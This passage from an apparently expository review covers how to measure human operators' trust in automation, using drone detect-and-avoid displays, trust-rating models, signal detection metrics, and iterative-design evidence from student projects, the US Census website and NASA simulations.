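Some of the questions are also irrelevant to a drone pilot. One is about whether legal and technological structures provided by the government protect the user, and a designer cannot change the answer by redrawing an alert. The ranges may help a team notice an extreme score worth discussing with the operator, but they cannot establish that the operator's trust matches the system's capabilities.

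### Ratings during the task

A trust questionnaire given at the end of a session reduces the whole session to one number, which depends on what the operator remembers. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists this recall bias among the main limitations of self-report. Yet about a third of the studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review of appropriate trust measured trust only once.

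Repeated ratings can connect a change in trust to its cause. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes two driving-simulator experiments in which participants rated their trust several times during an automated drive. The ratings tracked trust through a takeover request and, for some participants, a malfunction. In a less demanding method, which Kohn and colleagues call dynamic reporting, people indicate only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since their last report. Each report takes one key press but means little on its own, and a missed report distorts everything after it.

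Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used dynamic reporting to build a model that might eventually make most of the reports unnecessary. Fifty-one people each supervised a simulated swarm of robots that searched a square 50 km across for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring whose radius the supervisor could change with a slider. Widening the ring covered the area faster but made detection of survivors less reliable. Participants also did subtractions in a chat window, to divide their attention.

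Each participant had a one-minute practice and two full sessions. A 14-item questionnaire before each session provided a starting value for trust between 0% and 100%. During the session, each report of a change moved that value up or down by 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. Williams and colleagues then fitted the equation

T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G

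where T[k] is trust at step k and P[k] is the swarm's recent performance. A is the share of existing trust that carries over to the next step, B is the effect of performance, and G is a constant. To calculate P, they took the rate at which the swarm had recently found survivors and subtracted half its average rate for the session so far. They fitted one set of coefficients for times when P was negative and another for times when it was not, which allows trust to fall faster than it recovers. Extra rules kept it between 0% and 100%.

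The participants fell into three clusters according to their values of A. About 59% were "ambivalent", meaning their trust carried over to a similar degree whether things went well or badly. About 33% were "pessimistic", meaning they lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. The remaining 8%, or about four people, were "optimistic" and showed the opposite pattern.

Williams and colleagues fitted the models to the first session, used them to predict trust in the second, and compared their worst prediction errors. The single model for everybody had a larger worst error than the models fitted to individuals, and the pessimistic and optimistic cluster models had smaller worst errors than the individual models. They attribute the cluster models' advantage to overfitting, because some people responded differently in the second session and a model that closely followed their first session predicted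 badly. This is plausible, but if each cluster model's figure covers only the members of that cluster, part of the advantage comes from the smaller group, since the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 50.

The fitted coefficients are another reason for caution. In the pessimistic cluster, B is negative whether the swarm is doing well or badly, so the model implies that, other things being equal, finding survivors faster would lower these operators' trust. More likely, P did not capture what they were reacting to. The operator's slider setting also affected how many survivors the swarm found, so it is hard to distinguish a loss of trust in the swarm from regret about the radius.

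A design team can use this kind of record without the model. If six pilots report less trust within ten seconds of the same turn, the team knows which part of the display to examine. However, people who have to report their trust every 45 seconds will probably think about it, and check the system, more than they would at work, so it is worth running some sessions without the reports to see whether behaviour differs.

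### Acceptance, override, monitoring and response time

Experimenters can record operators' behaviour without interrupting them, but they use questionnaires more often. Mehrotra and colleagues found that about 26% of studies of appropriate trust used behaviour alone, and about 20% combined it with self-reports. Behaviour is hard to interpret because every action that could indicate trust has other possible causes, as the table shows for the drone pilot.

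| Measure | Expected with more trust | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The pilot accepts more proposed routes | No time to find an alternative, or the pilot had already chosen the same route |
| Override | The pilot takes over less often | Low confidence in their own flying, or awkward manual controls |
| Monitoring | The pilot checks the radar data less often | A busy radio, or data that are easy to read at a glance |
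| Response time | The pilot accepts more quickly | A clearer symbol, or a more urgent encounter |

To find out whether a proposal changed the pilot's mind, experimenters can ask the pilot to choose a manoeuvre before seeing the software's route. The switch percentage is the share of cases in which the pilot then switches to the software's choice. This measure excludes agreement by coincidence, but the procedure changes the task, since a pilot in service would see the route immediately. A team might use it in only a few scenarios.

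Kohn and colleagues describe how to interpret overrides by asking operators how much they trust the system and how confident they are in doing the task themselves. If trust exceeds self-confidence, the operator should tend to rely on the system.

Monitoring and acceptance can also change independently. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the display marked the model's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning, people checked fewer outside sources but did not agree with the model more often. Measuring acceptance alone would not have revealed the drop in checking. For the pilot, the equivalent of an outside source might be the raw radar picture, and the team can log how often the pilot opens it or measure how long they look at it with an eye tracker.

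Response time on a side task can also help measure trust. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people usually respond faster on a side task when they trust the system doing the main one, presumably because they have attention to spare. But *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that there may be no behaviour to observe if the system needs nothing from the operator for long periods. Inactivity alone doesn't show trust, since the operator may instead be bored or asleep.

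Operators' trust ratings do not always match their actions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites studies that found a strong relationship between the two and others that did not, including one that introduced the term "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the correlation is usually positive but varies widely in strength. A team should therefore expect some disagreement between ratings and logged actions, and treat it as a reason to interview the operator. For example, a pilot who rates the system at 6 out of 7 but rejects half its routes may have found a flaw that the designers do not know about.

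### Physiological signals

Two people can make the same choice in different states of mind, which *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* gives as one reason researchers have looked beyond actions to signals from the body. Kohn and colleagues list skin conductance, eye movements, heart rate and brain activity. Experimenters can record all four continuously without asking the operator any questions.

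Lower skin conductance tends to accompany higher trust, probably because people who trust a system are less aroused. But a drone pilot's skin conductance also rises when another aircraft gets close, however good the software is. Kohn and colleagues therefore link skin conductance and heart rate to perceived risk as well as trust. To separate the effects of trust and perceived risk, experimenters would have to compare displays in encounters of equal danger and workload.

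*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that a measure should be judged mainly by whether it captures what it is supposed to capture. Physiological signals do this worst and usually require special equipment to record, so they are not worth the trouble for most design teams. Eye tracking is the exception, because it shows directly what the operator checks.

### Comparing trust with reliability

None of these measures alone can show that trust is well calibrated. The team also needs to know how reliable the system actually was in the conditions the operator faced. Wischnewski and colleagues applied this requirement in their survey, excluding studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but did not take the system's ability into account.

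The obvious calculation is to put both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract:

gap = trust − reliability

A positive gap would mean overtrust and a negative one undertrust. If a pilot expects 14 of the next 20 proposed routes to be sound and 16 are, the gap is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, and the pilot slightly underestimates the software. The subtraction makes sense because both numbers are shares of sound routes.

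Comparing trust with reliability makes much less sense when trust is measured with a questionnaire. Suppose the pilot's average rating is 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the software is right 72% of the time. One analyst converts the rating by its position between the ends of the scale, (5.2 − 1)/6 = 0.70, and finds slight undertrust. Another divides by the maximum, 5.2/7 = 0.74, and finds slight overtrust. Neither conversion is better justified than the other, because a rating of "5" for "The system has integrity" is not a probability. The positive skew that Gutzwiller and colleagues found would shift either result towards overtrust.

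Mehrotra and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that match trust ratings to a fixed reliability figure. The system's appearance can affect the rating, and trust changes over time while the reliability figure does not. Some researchers avoid the problem of scales by making the system better or worse and checking that trust moves in the same direction. This is safer but incomplete, because trust can move in the right direction and still be inappropriate. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of trust that rises only from very low to low as a nearly perfect system becomes perfect.

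Asking operators how many routes they expect to be sound solves the problem of units, but it measures a belief about reliability, which is narrower than trust. Lee and See would place that belief one step before the attitude of trust, and Kohn and colleagues advise against inferring trust from such questions alone. The question is still worth asking because a team can correct a false belief about reliability with better training or a better display.

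Researchers need to measure reliability as carefully as trust. If the software is right in 80 of 100 encounters drawn at random from service, its true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. If the experimenters staged the encounters, they chose the 80% rate themselves, and an operator who has learned to expect that rate would be much too suspicious of software that fails once in 1,000 flights.

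### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A more useful approach for most operator experiments is to look at individual decisions. Each time the system recommends something, the recommendation is right or wrong and the operator accepts or rejects it. Two shares summarise the results:

H = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations

F = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

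An ideal operator has an H of 1 and an F of 0. Somebody who accepts everything has 1 for both. These two shares are the inputs to signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. It uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. The two measures are

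d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The measure d′, pronounced "d-prime", describes discrimination, the operator's ability to rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. It is zero for an operator who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. A second measure, c, describes the tendency to accept recommendations. It is negative for operators who lean towards accepting them and positive for those who lean towards rejecting them.

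In an invented example, a team tests two versions of a display. In each test, the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Rejecting a right recommendation does one unit of harm, for instance by causing a delay, and accepting a wrong one does five.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 15 |
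| H | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Tendency to accept, c | −0.29 | −1.16 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 81 |
| Total cost | 56 | 79 |

With version B, operators accept more advice and make 81 correct decisions, up from 76 with version A (64 right recommendations accepted and 12 wrong ones rejected). They also accept 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from eight. Version B looks better by the usual standards, since many of the studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed use a count of this kind, which adds appropriate agreement to appropriate disagreement. It does worse if accepting a wrong recommendation counts five times as much as rejecting a right one. The weighted error total is then 8 × 5 + 16 = 56 for version A and 15 × 5 + 4 = 79 for version B.

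Operators were slightly worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones with version B, but there were so few wrong recommendations that the difference of 0.13 in d′ could easily be chance. Even if all 200 decisions were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −1.1 to +0.9. Version B also made operators more willing to accept advice in general. This change, measured by c, is much clearer, with an interval from about −1.4 to −0.4.

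One can also calculate how willing they ought to be. Under the model behind d′, the value of c with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong one) ÷ (share right × cost of rejecting a right one)]

For version A, this is ln[(0.2 × 5)/(0.8 × 1)]/1.10, or about 0.20, and for version B it is about 0.23. Both groups of operators should therefore have leaned slightly towards rejecting the advice. If they had, the costs would have been about 52 for version A and 56 for version B. Almost all of version B's disadvantage comes from excessive acceptance, so the team should look into why operators accept its advice so readily before adding more information.

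The conclusion depends on the costs and on how often the software is wrong. Version A has the lower cost only if accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than about 1.7 times as much as rejecting a right one. With the cost ratio at five and the same H and F, version B has the lower cost once fewer than about 8% of recommendations are wrong. At 5% wrong, the cost per 100 recommendations would be 29 for version A and 23.5 for version B. A team that stages many errors to see how people handle them therefore needs to reweight the results to the error rate expected in service before it chooses a display. Operators who rarely see an error may also accept more of the errors that do occur.

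If an operator accepts all or none of the wrong recommendations, z is infinite. The common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so that five out of five becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92. With only five wrong recommendations per person, though, individual values of d′ will be very rough, and the team will learn more by analysing all operators together with a model that allows for differences between them.

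Somebody also has to decide which recommendations were right, and Benk and Sokol's objection applies when nobody can tell. H and F describe reliance, so they do not show why an operator accepted a recommendation.

### What to record in every round

The most important record is a log with one line for each recommendation. Each line should record the interface and software versions, what was on the screen, whether the recommendation was right, what the operator did, how long they took, and what they checked first. The team should decide what counts as a right recommendation before the session, and apply that rule without looking at the operator's choice. Otherwise they will be tempted to excuse a pilot who accepted a route that turned out badly.

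| When | What to ask or record | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | Previous experience with the system, and confidence in doing the task without it | Overrides by operators who prefer their own judgement, and trust that comes from familiarity |
| During each scenario | The log of recommendations, other tasks in progress, and any interruption | Acceptance or rejection that workload may have caused |
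| Between scenarios | The three-item trust scale, and how many of the next 20 recommendations the operator expects to be right | When trust changed, and whether the belief behind it is accurate |
| After the session | The full questionnaire, with trust, distrust and familiarity scored separately, and the operator's reasons for selected decisions | Wariness that a single score would hide, and faults in the display or the software |

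Participants in a trust study should lose something when they make errors, even if only points. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 78% of the user studies they reviewed included some element of risk, usually through points or performance-based pay, and they doubt that people with nothing to lose demonstrate trust. The penalties should roughly match the consequences of the same errors in real operation. If accepting a bad route loses no more points than rejecting a good one, a sensible participant will accept routes more readily than a pilot should.

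Before it sees the results, the team should also write down how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, using a figure from the people responsible for safety. Otherwise, designers who preferred version B in the invented example could justify it afterwards by arguing that a wrong acceptance was only one and a half times as bad as a wrong rejection. If the team keeps the full log as well as the averages, others can check such a choice later, when flight tests have given a better estimate of how often the software is wrong.

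## Whether refined interfaces perform better than specified ones

The fairest comparison of the two approaches would have several teams build the same interface, half specifying it in advance and half refining it with operators, and would then test each result on new operators. The closest experiment to this was done more than 40 years ago on ordinary software. The evidence from autonomous systems is more recent and detailed, but it follows a series of displays through successive simulations, with no competing team for comparison.

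### Seven teams, one program

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, had seven student teams write the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects. Each team designed its own user interface. Four teams wrote a requirements specification and a design specification before they finished the program. The other three wrote neither, but had to produce a working prototype halfway through the ten-week project. Boehm and colleagues then tried each program and rated it from 0 to 10 on four qualities, including robustness, or protection from crashes and lost data.

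Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage later gave the task to two more teams, which combined the approaches (*Prototyping and Specifying*, 1995). The table gives the average for each group.

| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed (2 later teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
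| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

In the original experiment, the prototyping teams did about 45% less work and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams, but their total score across four ratings was almost the same (18.23, against 18.17 for the specifying teams). The prototyped programs were easier to use and to learn. The specified programs did more, were more robust, and had more coherent designs whose parts were easier to fit together.

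In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of research on this question, Kwan and Berry suggest that some of the extra code came from specifying teams, who would happily accept a new feature because it was "just another sentence in the spec", while prototyping teams would add it only if there was time.

Prototyping probably saved less effort than it appears to have. Three of the four specifying teams had three members, but only one of the three prototyping teams did. Per person, the specifying students worked about 212 hours and the prototyping students about 139, or a third less. The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, averaging 53 months against 36. With only seven teams, a few unusually good programmers could have produced much of the difference. Kwan and Berry mention an older experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another.

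A more basic problem with using this experiment to judge refinement is that it compared building a prototype early with writing a specification early. It did not test what happens when a team repeatedly watches intended users at work and changes the interface in response. The course leaders commented on both the prototypes and the specifications, and Boehm and colleagues did the final ratings themselves.

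The mixed teams got the highest ratings on all four qualities. They followed the Spiral Model, in which a team begins each cycle by listing the main risks and then chooses a prototype or a specification to deal with them. But they worked more than twice as many hours as the prototyping teams and had better programming tools, graphical screens and fewer other courses. They had also helped to design the experiment, and two of the three people who rated their programs had supervised them.

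Mathiassen and colleagues accept that these differences make the absolute scores hard to compare, so they rely on the pattern, in which robustness was the prototyping teams' lowest score and the mixed teams' highest. This is encouraging, but two teams are too few to establish the pattern. Their theoretical argument for mixing is better. Analysts have to simplify a problem to make it manageable, and they can only find out by experiment whether the simplified version is right. Experiments in turn produce a mass of new information that needs analysis. Boeing needed both better analysis and better experiments for the 737 MAX.

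### From student projects to drones

The finding about ease of use is most likely to apply to autonomous systems. The user interface made up around 70% of the code in these programs, and people notice an awkward screen more easily when they can try it. The saving in effort is much less likely to apply, because each round of drone experiments takes much more work.

The lower robustness of the prototyped programs would also matter far more in a drone. The user of a cost estimator can restart it after a crash, but a pilot who loses the traffic display may not have time to. The cost estimator also never acted on its own, so its users never had to decide whether to let it continue. Two or three students can keep a design coherent by talking, but the several companies that build a drone, its radar and its ground station cannot.

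Kwan and Berry warn that methods which work on small problems do not always work on large ones, and the evidence they collect from larger projects is mixed. Among 25 NASA projects, those that spent more of their budget on studying the problem beforehand tended to have smaller cost overruns. Overruns reached 165% when this work took 4% of the development cost, and were as low as 20% when it took 23%. In a survey of 29 software projects, however, early prototypes were associated with higher productivity and fewer defects. A requirements specification was also associated with higher productivity, but that link disappeared once the analysts took other practices into account. Nobody assigned these projects to one approach or the other, so the managers who studied or prototyped early may have been better managers.

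### Gains from one version to the next

Most of the evidence for refinement compares an interface with its own earlier versions. Nielsen (1993), in *Iterative user-interface design*, reports four case studies in which the median improvement in overall usability was 38% per iteration and 165% from the first version to the last. The two figures are consistent, because three successive gains of 38% compound to about 163%.

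The gains were smaller in the 1993 study by Skip Bailey that Bailey summarises. Each programmer built a system and improved it after usability tests. Users of the later versions completed 16% more tasks, and their performance time was 26% better. More recently, the investment company Fidelity tested its website with 16 people, redesigned it and tested it again with 14. The share of correct answers rose from 67% to 87%, and the average time per task fell from 68 to 51 seconds.

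None of these studies included a second team that spent the same time improving the interface without user tests, so Bailey goes too far in concluding that testing, changing and retesting is the only method with evidence behind it. Fidelity's redesign also drew on an expert review, which found 89 problems on paper, so the improvement cannot be credited entirely to user tests.

Percentage gains also depend heavily on how bad the first version was. Suppose one team refines an interface until the share of tasks that users complete rises from 50% to 75%, while another team specifies its interface carefully and gets 80% on the first attempt. The refining team could truthfully report a 50% improvement, but its interface would still perform worse.

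### Why the US Census website got worse

Refining an interface does not always improve it. *Conducting Iterative Usability Testing on a Web Site* describes four rounds of tests over 18 months on a new version of American FactFinder, the US Census Bureau's public website for population and economic data. Usability rose over the first three rounds and fell in the fourth.

| Round | What participants used | Participants | Tasks completed | Satisfaction (1 to 9) |
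|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper pages | 7 novices | 40% | 4.79 |
| 2 | Images of pages on a screen | 7 novices, 7 experts | 55% (novices), 56% (experts) | 5.69 |
| 3 | Partly clickable pages | 6 novices, 7 experts | 74% (novices), 84% (experts) | 6.66 |
| 4 | Clickable pages with some real data | 8 novices | 52% | 5.20 |

The fall came from a window for choosing a state or other area. No participant had seen this window in the earlier rounds. When people clicked on a state, the site added it to a list of selections in the corner and updated the search results. But the window was so large that it covered the results, and most people did not notice the change in the list. They clicked on the state repeatedly and concluded that the site was not working. The designers had expected people to realize that the results were underneath.

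Participants did much worse on tasks that depended on choosing an area. In the second round, 86% of participants could find all the information about a particular neighbourhood, but in the fourth only 50% could. Finding a city on a map did not depend on the new window, and the success rate for that task stayed at 86%.

The parts of the site that the team had tested and changed improved. In the second round, only 21% of participants worked out how to change the colours of a map, because the option was called "Data Classes". The designers renamed it "Colors and Data Classes", and in the next round 92% succeeded. The increase is large enough to be good evidence that the new label helped, even with 13 or 14 participants.

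Another fix had a side effect. Participants had overlooked a button called "Enable Table Tools", so the designers renamed it "Modify Table". People then found it easily, but tried to use it to add new areas to a table, which it could not do. With the deadline approaching, the developers chose the remedy that needed the least programming, a note telling people to go back to the search page. The fourth round did not show whether the note worked, because the new window stopped participants before they reached it.

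The rise over the first three rounds is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the tasks kept changing. Only two of the six tasks in the third round had appeared in the second. The participants changed too, so the fairest measure of the final drop is the fall among novices, from 74% to 52%.

The window broke a very old rule that a system should show users the effect of what they have just done. A check against written guidelines might have caught the problem before any user testing, which is an argument for specification. The usability team thought that it should have tested this part earlier on paper, and that it might have helped by joining the project while others were still gathering requirements. This suggests that a new function on a drone display needs its own early tests, however many rounds the rest of the screen has been through.

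### NASA's simulations of drone displays

Shively and Fern's briefing describes the fullest case from autonomy, a series of simulations. NASA wanted to find the minimum that a remote pilot's display must show for the pilot to stay safely away from other aircraft. The three main simulations (PT4, iHITL and PT5) all used professional drone pilots, realistic air traffic and a person playing the controller. Response time here runs from the first alert until the pilot sends the final manoeuvre to the drone.

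| Simulation | Pilots | How the displays differed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT4 | 12 | Basic or advanced information, on a separate or an integrated screen | 32 to 45 seconds |
| iHITL | 9 | Which planning and recommendation tools the integrated screen offered | 16 to 21 seconds |
| PT5 | 16 | No guidance, a planning tool, or one of two kinds of coloured bands | 11 to 15 seconds for urgent alerts, 19 to 30 for less urgent ones |

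#### PT4: basic and advanced displays

*An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, reports the response times from PT4. The basic display showed where other aircraft were, how they were moving and which were a threat. It is the closest in the series to a specified interface, because NASA derived it from written sources. The advanced display added the predicted point of closest approach, a countdown, a recommended manoeuvre and a tool for trying out headings and altitudes. Each version appeared either on a separate screen or on the map pilots used to control the drone.

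Pilots responded significantly faster with the advanced displays. Fern and colleagues reported an advantage of 13.79 seconds, but this seems to be an arithmetical error. In Shively and Fern's briefing, pilots averaged 38.68 and 44.86 seconds with the two basic displays, and 35.60 and 32.35 seconds with the two advanced ones. The combined averages are therefore 41.77 seconds for basic and 33.98 for advanced, a difference of 7.79 seconds. These averages are consistent with the reported overall average of 37.87 seconds.

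The pilots began entering a manoeuvre at about the same time with both kinds of display, but they finished about nine seconds sooner with the advanced ones. The tools therefore seem to have helped pilots decide what to do rather than notice the danger.

Safety was harder to assess. With the integrated screen, the drone lost its safe distance from the other aircraft in 49% of encounters using the basic display and 28% using the advanced one. Without the integrated screen, the figures were 55% and 37%. Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, found that these differences were not statistically significant because results varied so much between scenarios. Warning time mattered more, as pilots who had less than about 15 seconds between the alert and the loss of safe distance almost never avoided it.

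#### iHITL: which tools help

For the next simulation, the team kept only the integrated screen and tested which of the advanced tools accounted for the improvement. One version had neither the planning tool nor the recommended manoeuvre, two had one each, and the fourth had both. The team also improved the training and added aircraft without transponders, which the drone's simulated radar could detect only within six nautical miles.

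In the simulation where pilots preferred the planning tool, they took about 16 seconds with the two versions that recommended a manoeuvre and about 20 with the others. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). When pilots had both tools, the drone lost its safe distance about half as often as when they had neither, but this difference was not significant either.

The version with both tools was roughly the same as the advanced integrated display in the earlier simulation, PT4, yet the average response time with it was 16 seconds, down from 32. Redesigning the display can therefore explain almost none of the improvement. Familiarity may explain some of the extra trust in OptiCarVis, but it can't explain the faster responses here because the two simulations used different pilots. Santiago and Mueller suggest that better training, a shorter and less tiring day, and having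 only one screen to learn helped the pilots. The new radar encounters may also have contributed, because their alerts came later and left less time to deliberate.

#### PT5: coloured bands

A separate Air Force study found that pilots responded faster to coloured bands than to a display with no guidance or one that gave a specific recommendation. The difference was not statistically significant, but NASA included two band displays in PT5. *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) describes PT5, in which every pilot flew with all four displays.

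| Display | Guidance | Encounters that ended in a loss of safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | None | Just under 20% |
| Vector planner | An arrow that changes colour as the pilot turns it to test a heading | About 10% |
| Stratway+ | Yellow bands over the headings and altitudes to avoid | 6% |
| Omni Bands | Bands whose colour and pattern also show how serious the threat is | 4% |

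Both band displays led to significantly fewer losses than the information-only display (p = 0.016 for Stratway+ and 0.001 for Omni Bands). Shively and Fern report lower loss rates for the same simulation, from 9% with information only to none with Omni Bands, but their results rank the displays in the same order. The rates may differ partly because Mueller and colleagues blamed the pilot for some losses that happened when the aircraft were already moving apart and the software gave no alert. All the losses they counted with Omni Bands were of this kind.

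The comparison between the vector planner and Omni Bands is some of the best evidence in the series that the form of an interface matters, because the same software worked out the guidance for both. With the planner, pilots had to turn the arrow to find out which headings were safe, while the bands showed them all at once. The rate of losses was more than twice as high with the planner, although with 16 pilots this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

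More warning time did not make up for a lack of guidance. Even with the full 70 to 80 seconds, pilots failed to keep a safe distance in nine of 36 encounters with the information-only display, compared with eight of 96 with the other three displays. Some avoided the other aircraft but then turned back to their route too soon, because the information-only display did not show when it was safe to do so.

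The losses were also less serious with bands. In an earlier version of their report, Mueller and colleagues combined how close the aircraft came with how long they stayed too close. The totals were 34.4 for information only, 30.9 for the planner, 18.8 for Stratway+ and 3.7 for Omni Bands.

Half the pilots saw other aircraft through a simulated sensor with realistic errors. They did not come too close to other aircraft more often than the remaining pilots did, but the errors caused false alerts about aircraft passing 500 feet above or below, just outside the 450-foot limit. Pilots sometimes manoeuvred unnecessarily. A calculation could have predicted the false alerts, but not how pilots would react to them.

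### From test results to a standard

NASA's results went into the draft minimum standard for these systems. The draft requires suggestive guidance, shown as bands, along with alerts and basic information about each aircraft. Mueller and colleagues had recommended bands based on PT5, and the pilots also said they preferred bands.

The response times helped to set requirements for the radar. In PT5, pilots needed about 15 seconds to respond to an urgent alert, and about 10 seconds more when they had to agree the manoeuvre with air traffic control. Shively and Fern added about 30 seconds for the drone to manoeuvre and 35 seconds for the safety margin itself:

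15 + 10 + 30 + 35 = 90 seconds

The radar must therefore detect another aircraft about 90 seconds before the closest approach, at a range of roughly six to eight nautical miles, depending on whether the pilot has to consult the controller. A team that specifies everything on paper would have to guess the first two numbers. If it guessed five seconds too low, a manufacturer could build a radar that met the standard but still warned pilots too late. Here the operator experiments came early enough to shape the hardware, which partly answers the worry that such experiments reveal these needs only when changes have become expensive.

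Two smaller simulations addressed remaining gaps. In one, ten pilots received advice from both the new system and TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system. They generally understood which advice took priority, but sometimes ignored a TCAS instruction or did the opposite, because TCAS cannot detect aircraft without transponders and might have sent them towards one. A designer who looked only at how often pilots complied would have counted these decisions as errors. The choice of how to show pilots the way back to a safe distance made little difference, so NASA concluded that manufacturers could use any of the methods tested.

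In the last experiment of the series, reported in *Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System*, Rorie, Fern and colleagues tested the draft standard itself. They brought back the separate screen and compared it with the integrated one. Pilots performed well with both, with no meaningful difference between the two.

That result corrects both designers' expectations and the earlier rounds. Before PT4, Fern and colleagues predicted that pilots would respond faster with an integrated screen, which was reasonable because they would not have to look back and forth. PT4 did not confirm this. The team still dropped the separate screen from the next simulation, partly because pilots had somewhat more losses with it, although that difference could easily have been chance. If NASA had written its standard then, it might have required every manufacturer to rebuild its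 control station. A separate screen is easier to develop and certify, so the final experiment may have saved the industry a good deal of money.

### What the NASA series proves

Pilots did much better in the later simulations than in the earlier ones, but the display designs explain only part of the improvement. In the briefing's figures, the drone lost its safe distance in about half of encounters when pilots used PT4's basic displays, but in only 9% when they used PT5's information-only display. Neither gave pilots any guidance, yet the drop of about 40 percentage points is far larger than the nine-point difference between the best and worst displays within PT5.

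Several things changed between those two simulations. NASA adopted a new definition of safe distance, which reduced the horizontal limit from 0.8 nautical miles (about 4,860 feet) to 4,000 feet, so some encounters that counted as losses in PT4 would have been acceptable in PT5. The team also improved the training and the simulator. Better alerts, which are part of the interface, probably helped as well, so refinement deserves some credit for the drop, but there is no way to tell how much.

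Comparisons within a single simulation are more trustworthy, because the same pilots used all the displays under the same conditions. PT5 shows convincingly that pilots keep a safer distance with bands than with no guidance. It shows much less about other kinds of guidance, because none of its displays recommended a specific manoeuvre, although displays that did so had performed better in iHITL. The simulations were also small, and the formula for sample size implies that groups of nine to 16 pilots could have missed many rarer problems.

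NASA may also not have needed several rounds to arrive at bands. It used the simulations to choose among several candidate designs, rather than developing bands through a series of corrections to the basic display. Fern and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which most drone pilots wanted manoeuvre recommendations on the screen at all times, so a team working only from that survey would have specified some form of guidance from the start. Its display might have performed nearly as well as NASA's final one, or it might have had the faults of the vector planner, which offered the right information but made pilots search for it.

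To settle this question, NASA would have had to give a second group the same avoidance software and published research and a similar budget, and ask it to finish a display without pilot tests. Both groups would then have frozen their designs, and new pilots would have flown with each display in encounters that neither group had seen. The second group could have used the money saved on simulators for a more thorough hazard analysis, which might have revealed the conflict with TCAS before any pilot met it. But it would have had much more trouble working out on paper that pilots need 15 seconds to respond.

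## Why operators' trust rises from one round to the next

Suppose a team redesigns a drone pilot's screen, invites the same pilots back for a second round, and finds that the average trust rating has gone up. The new screen may be the reason, but engineers may also have fixed the avoidance software between rounds, and the pilots have had more time to get used to the system. Some pilots will recognise their own suggestions on the screen and may think better of it as a result. And if the pilots who disliked the first version stayed away, the average would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

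It matters which of these is responsible, because the operators who later receive the finished system will not have taken part in the experiments.

| Cause of the higher ratings | Will it raise a new operator's trust? |
|---|---|
| A better interface | Yes |
| A more reliable system | Yes, but the old interface might have done as well |
| Familiarity | Only after similar time with the system |
| Having helped to shape the design | No |
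| Departure of dissatisfied operators | No, since new operators will include people like those who left |

When pilots leave a small panel, its average trust rating can change substantially. If eight pilots rate their trust at 5 and two rate it at 2, the average is 4.4. If those two drop out, the average rises to 5.0 even though no pilot's rating has changed. The team can avoid this error by comparing each pilot's rating only with that pilot's earlier one. Some bias may remain, however, because pilots whose trust is falling are probably more likely to leave. Those who stay would then show a larger rise than the whole panel would have.

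### Rising trust with an unchanged display

An exposure effect is a change in trust that comes from spending more time with a system while its interface stays the same. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) measured trust over three days without changing the interface. Fifty people in the United States watched an eight-minute video of city traffic each morning and evening. The researchers presented each video as a ride in an automated car. An overlay coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. Icons above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross.

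Real image-recognition software produced the overlay, so it contained real mistakes. One participant noticed that it had marked a statue as a person, and another noticed that it had missed several people at a bus stop. Yet mean trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Trust was significantly higher on both later days than on the first. The rise of 0.49 points is about half a standard deviation, and roughly 70% of it came between the first day and the second.

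Only 25 of the 50 participants answered the optional questions, and ten of those complained about incorrect visualisations. Some people therefore noticed the errors, but the comments don't show how many did or whether they trusted the car less than the others did.

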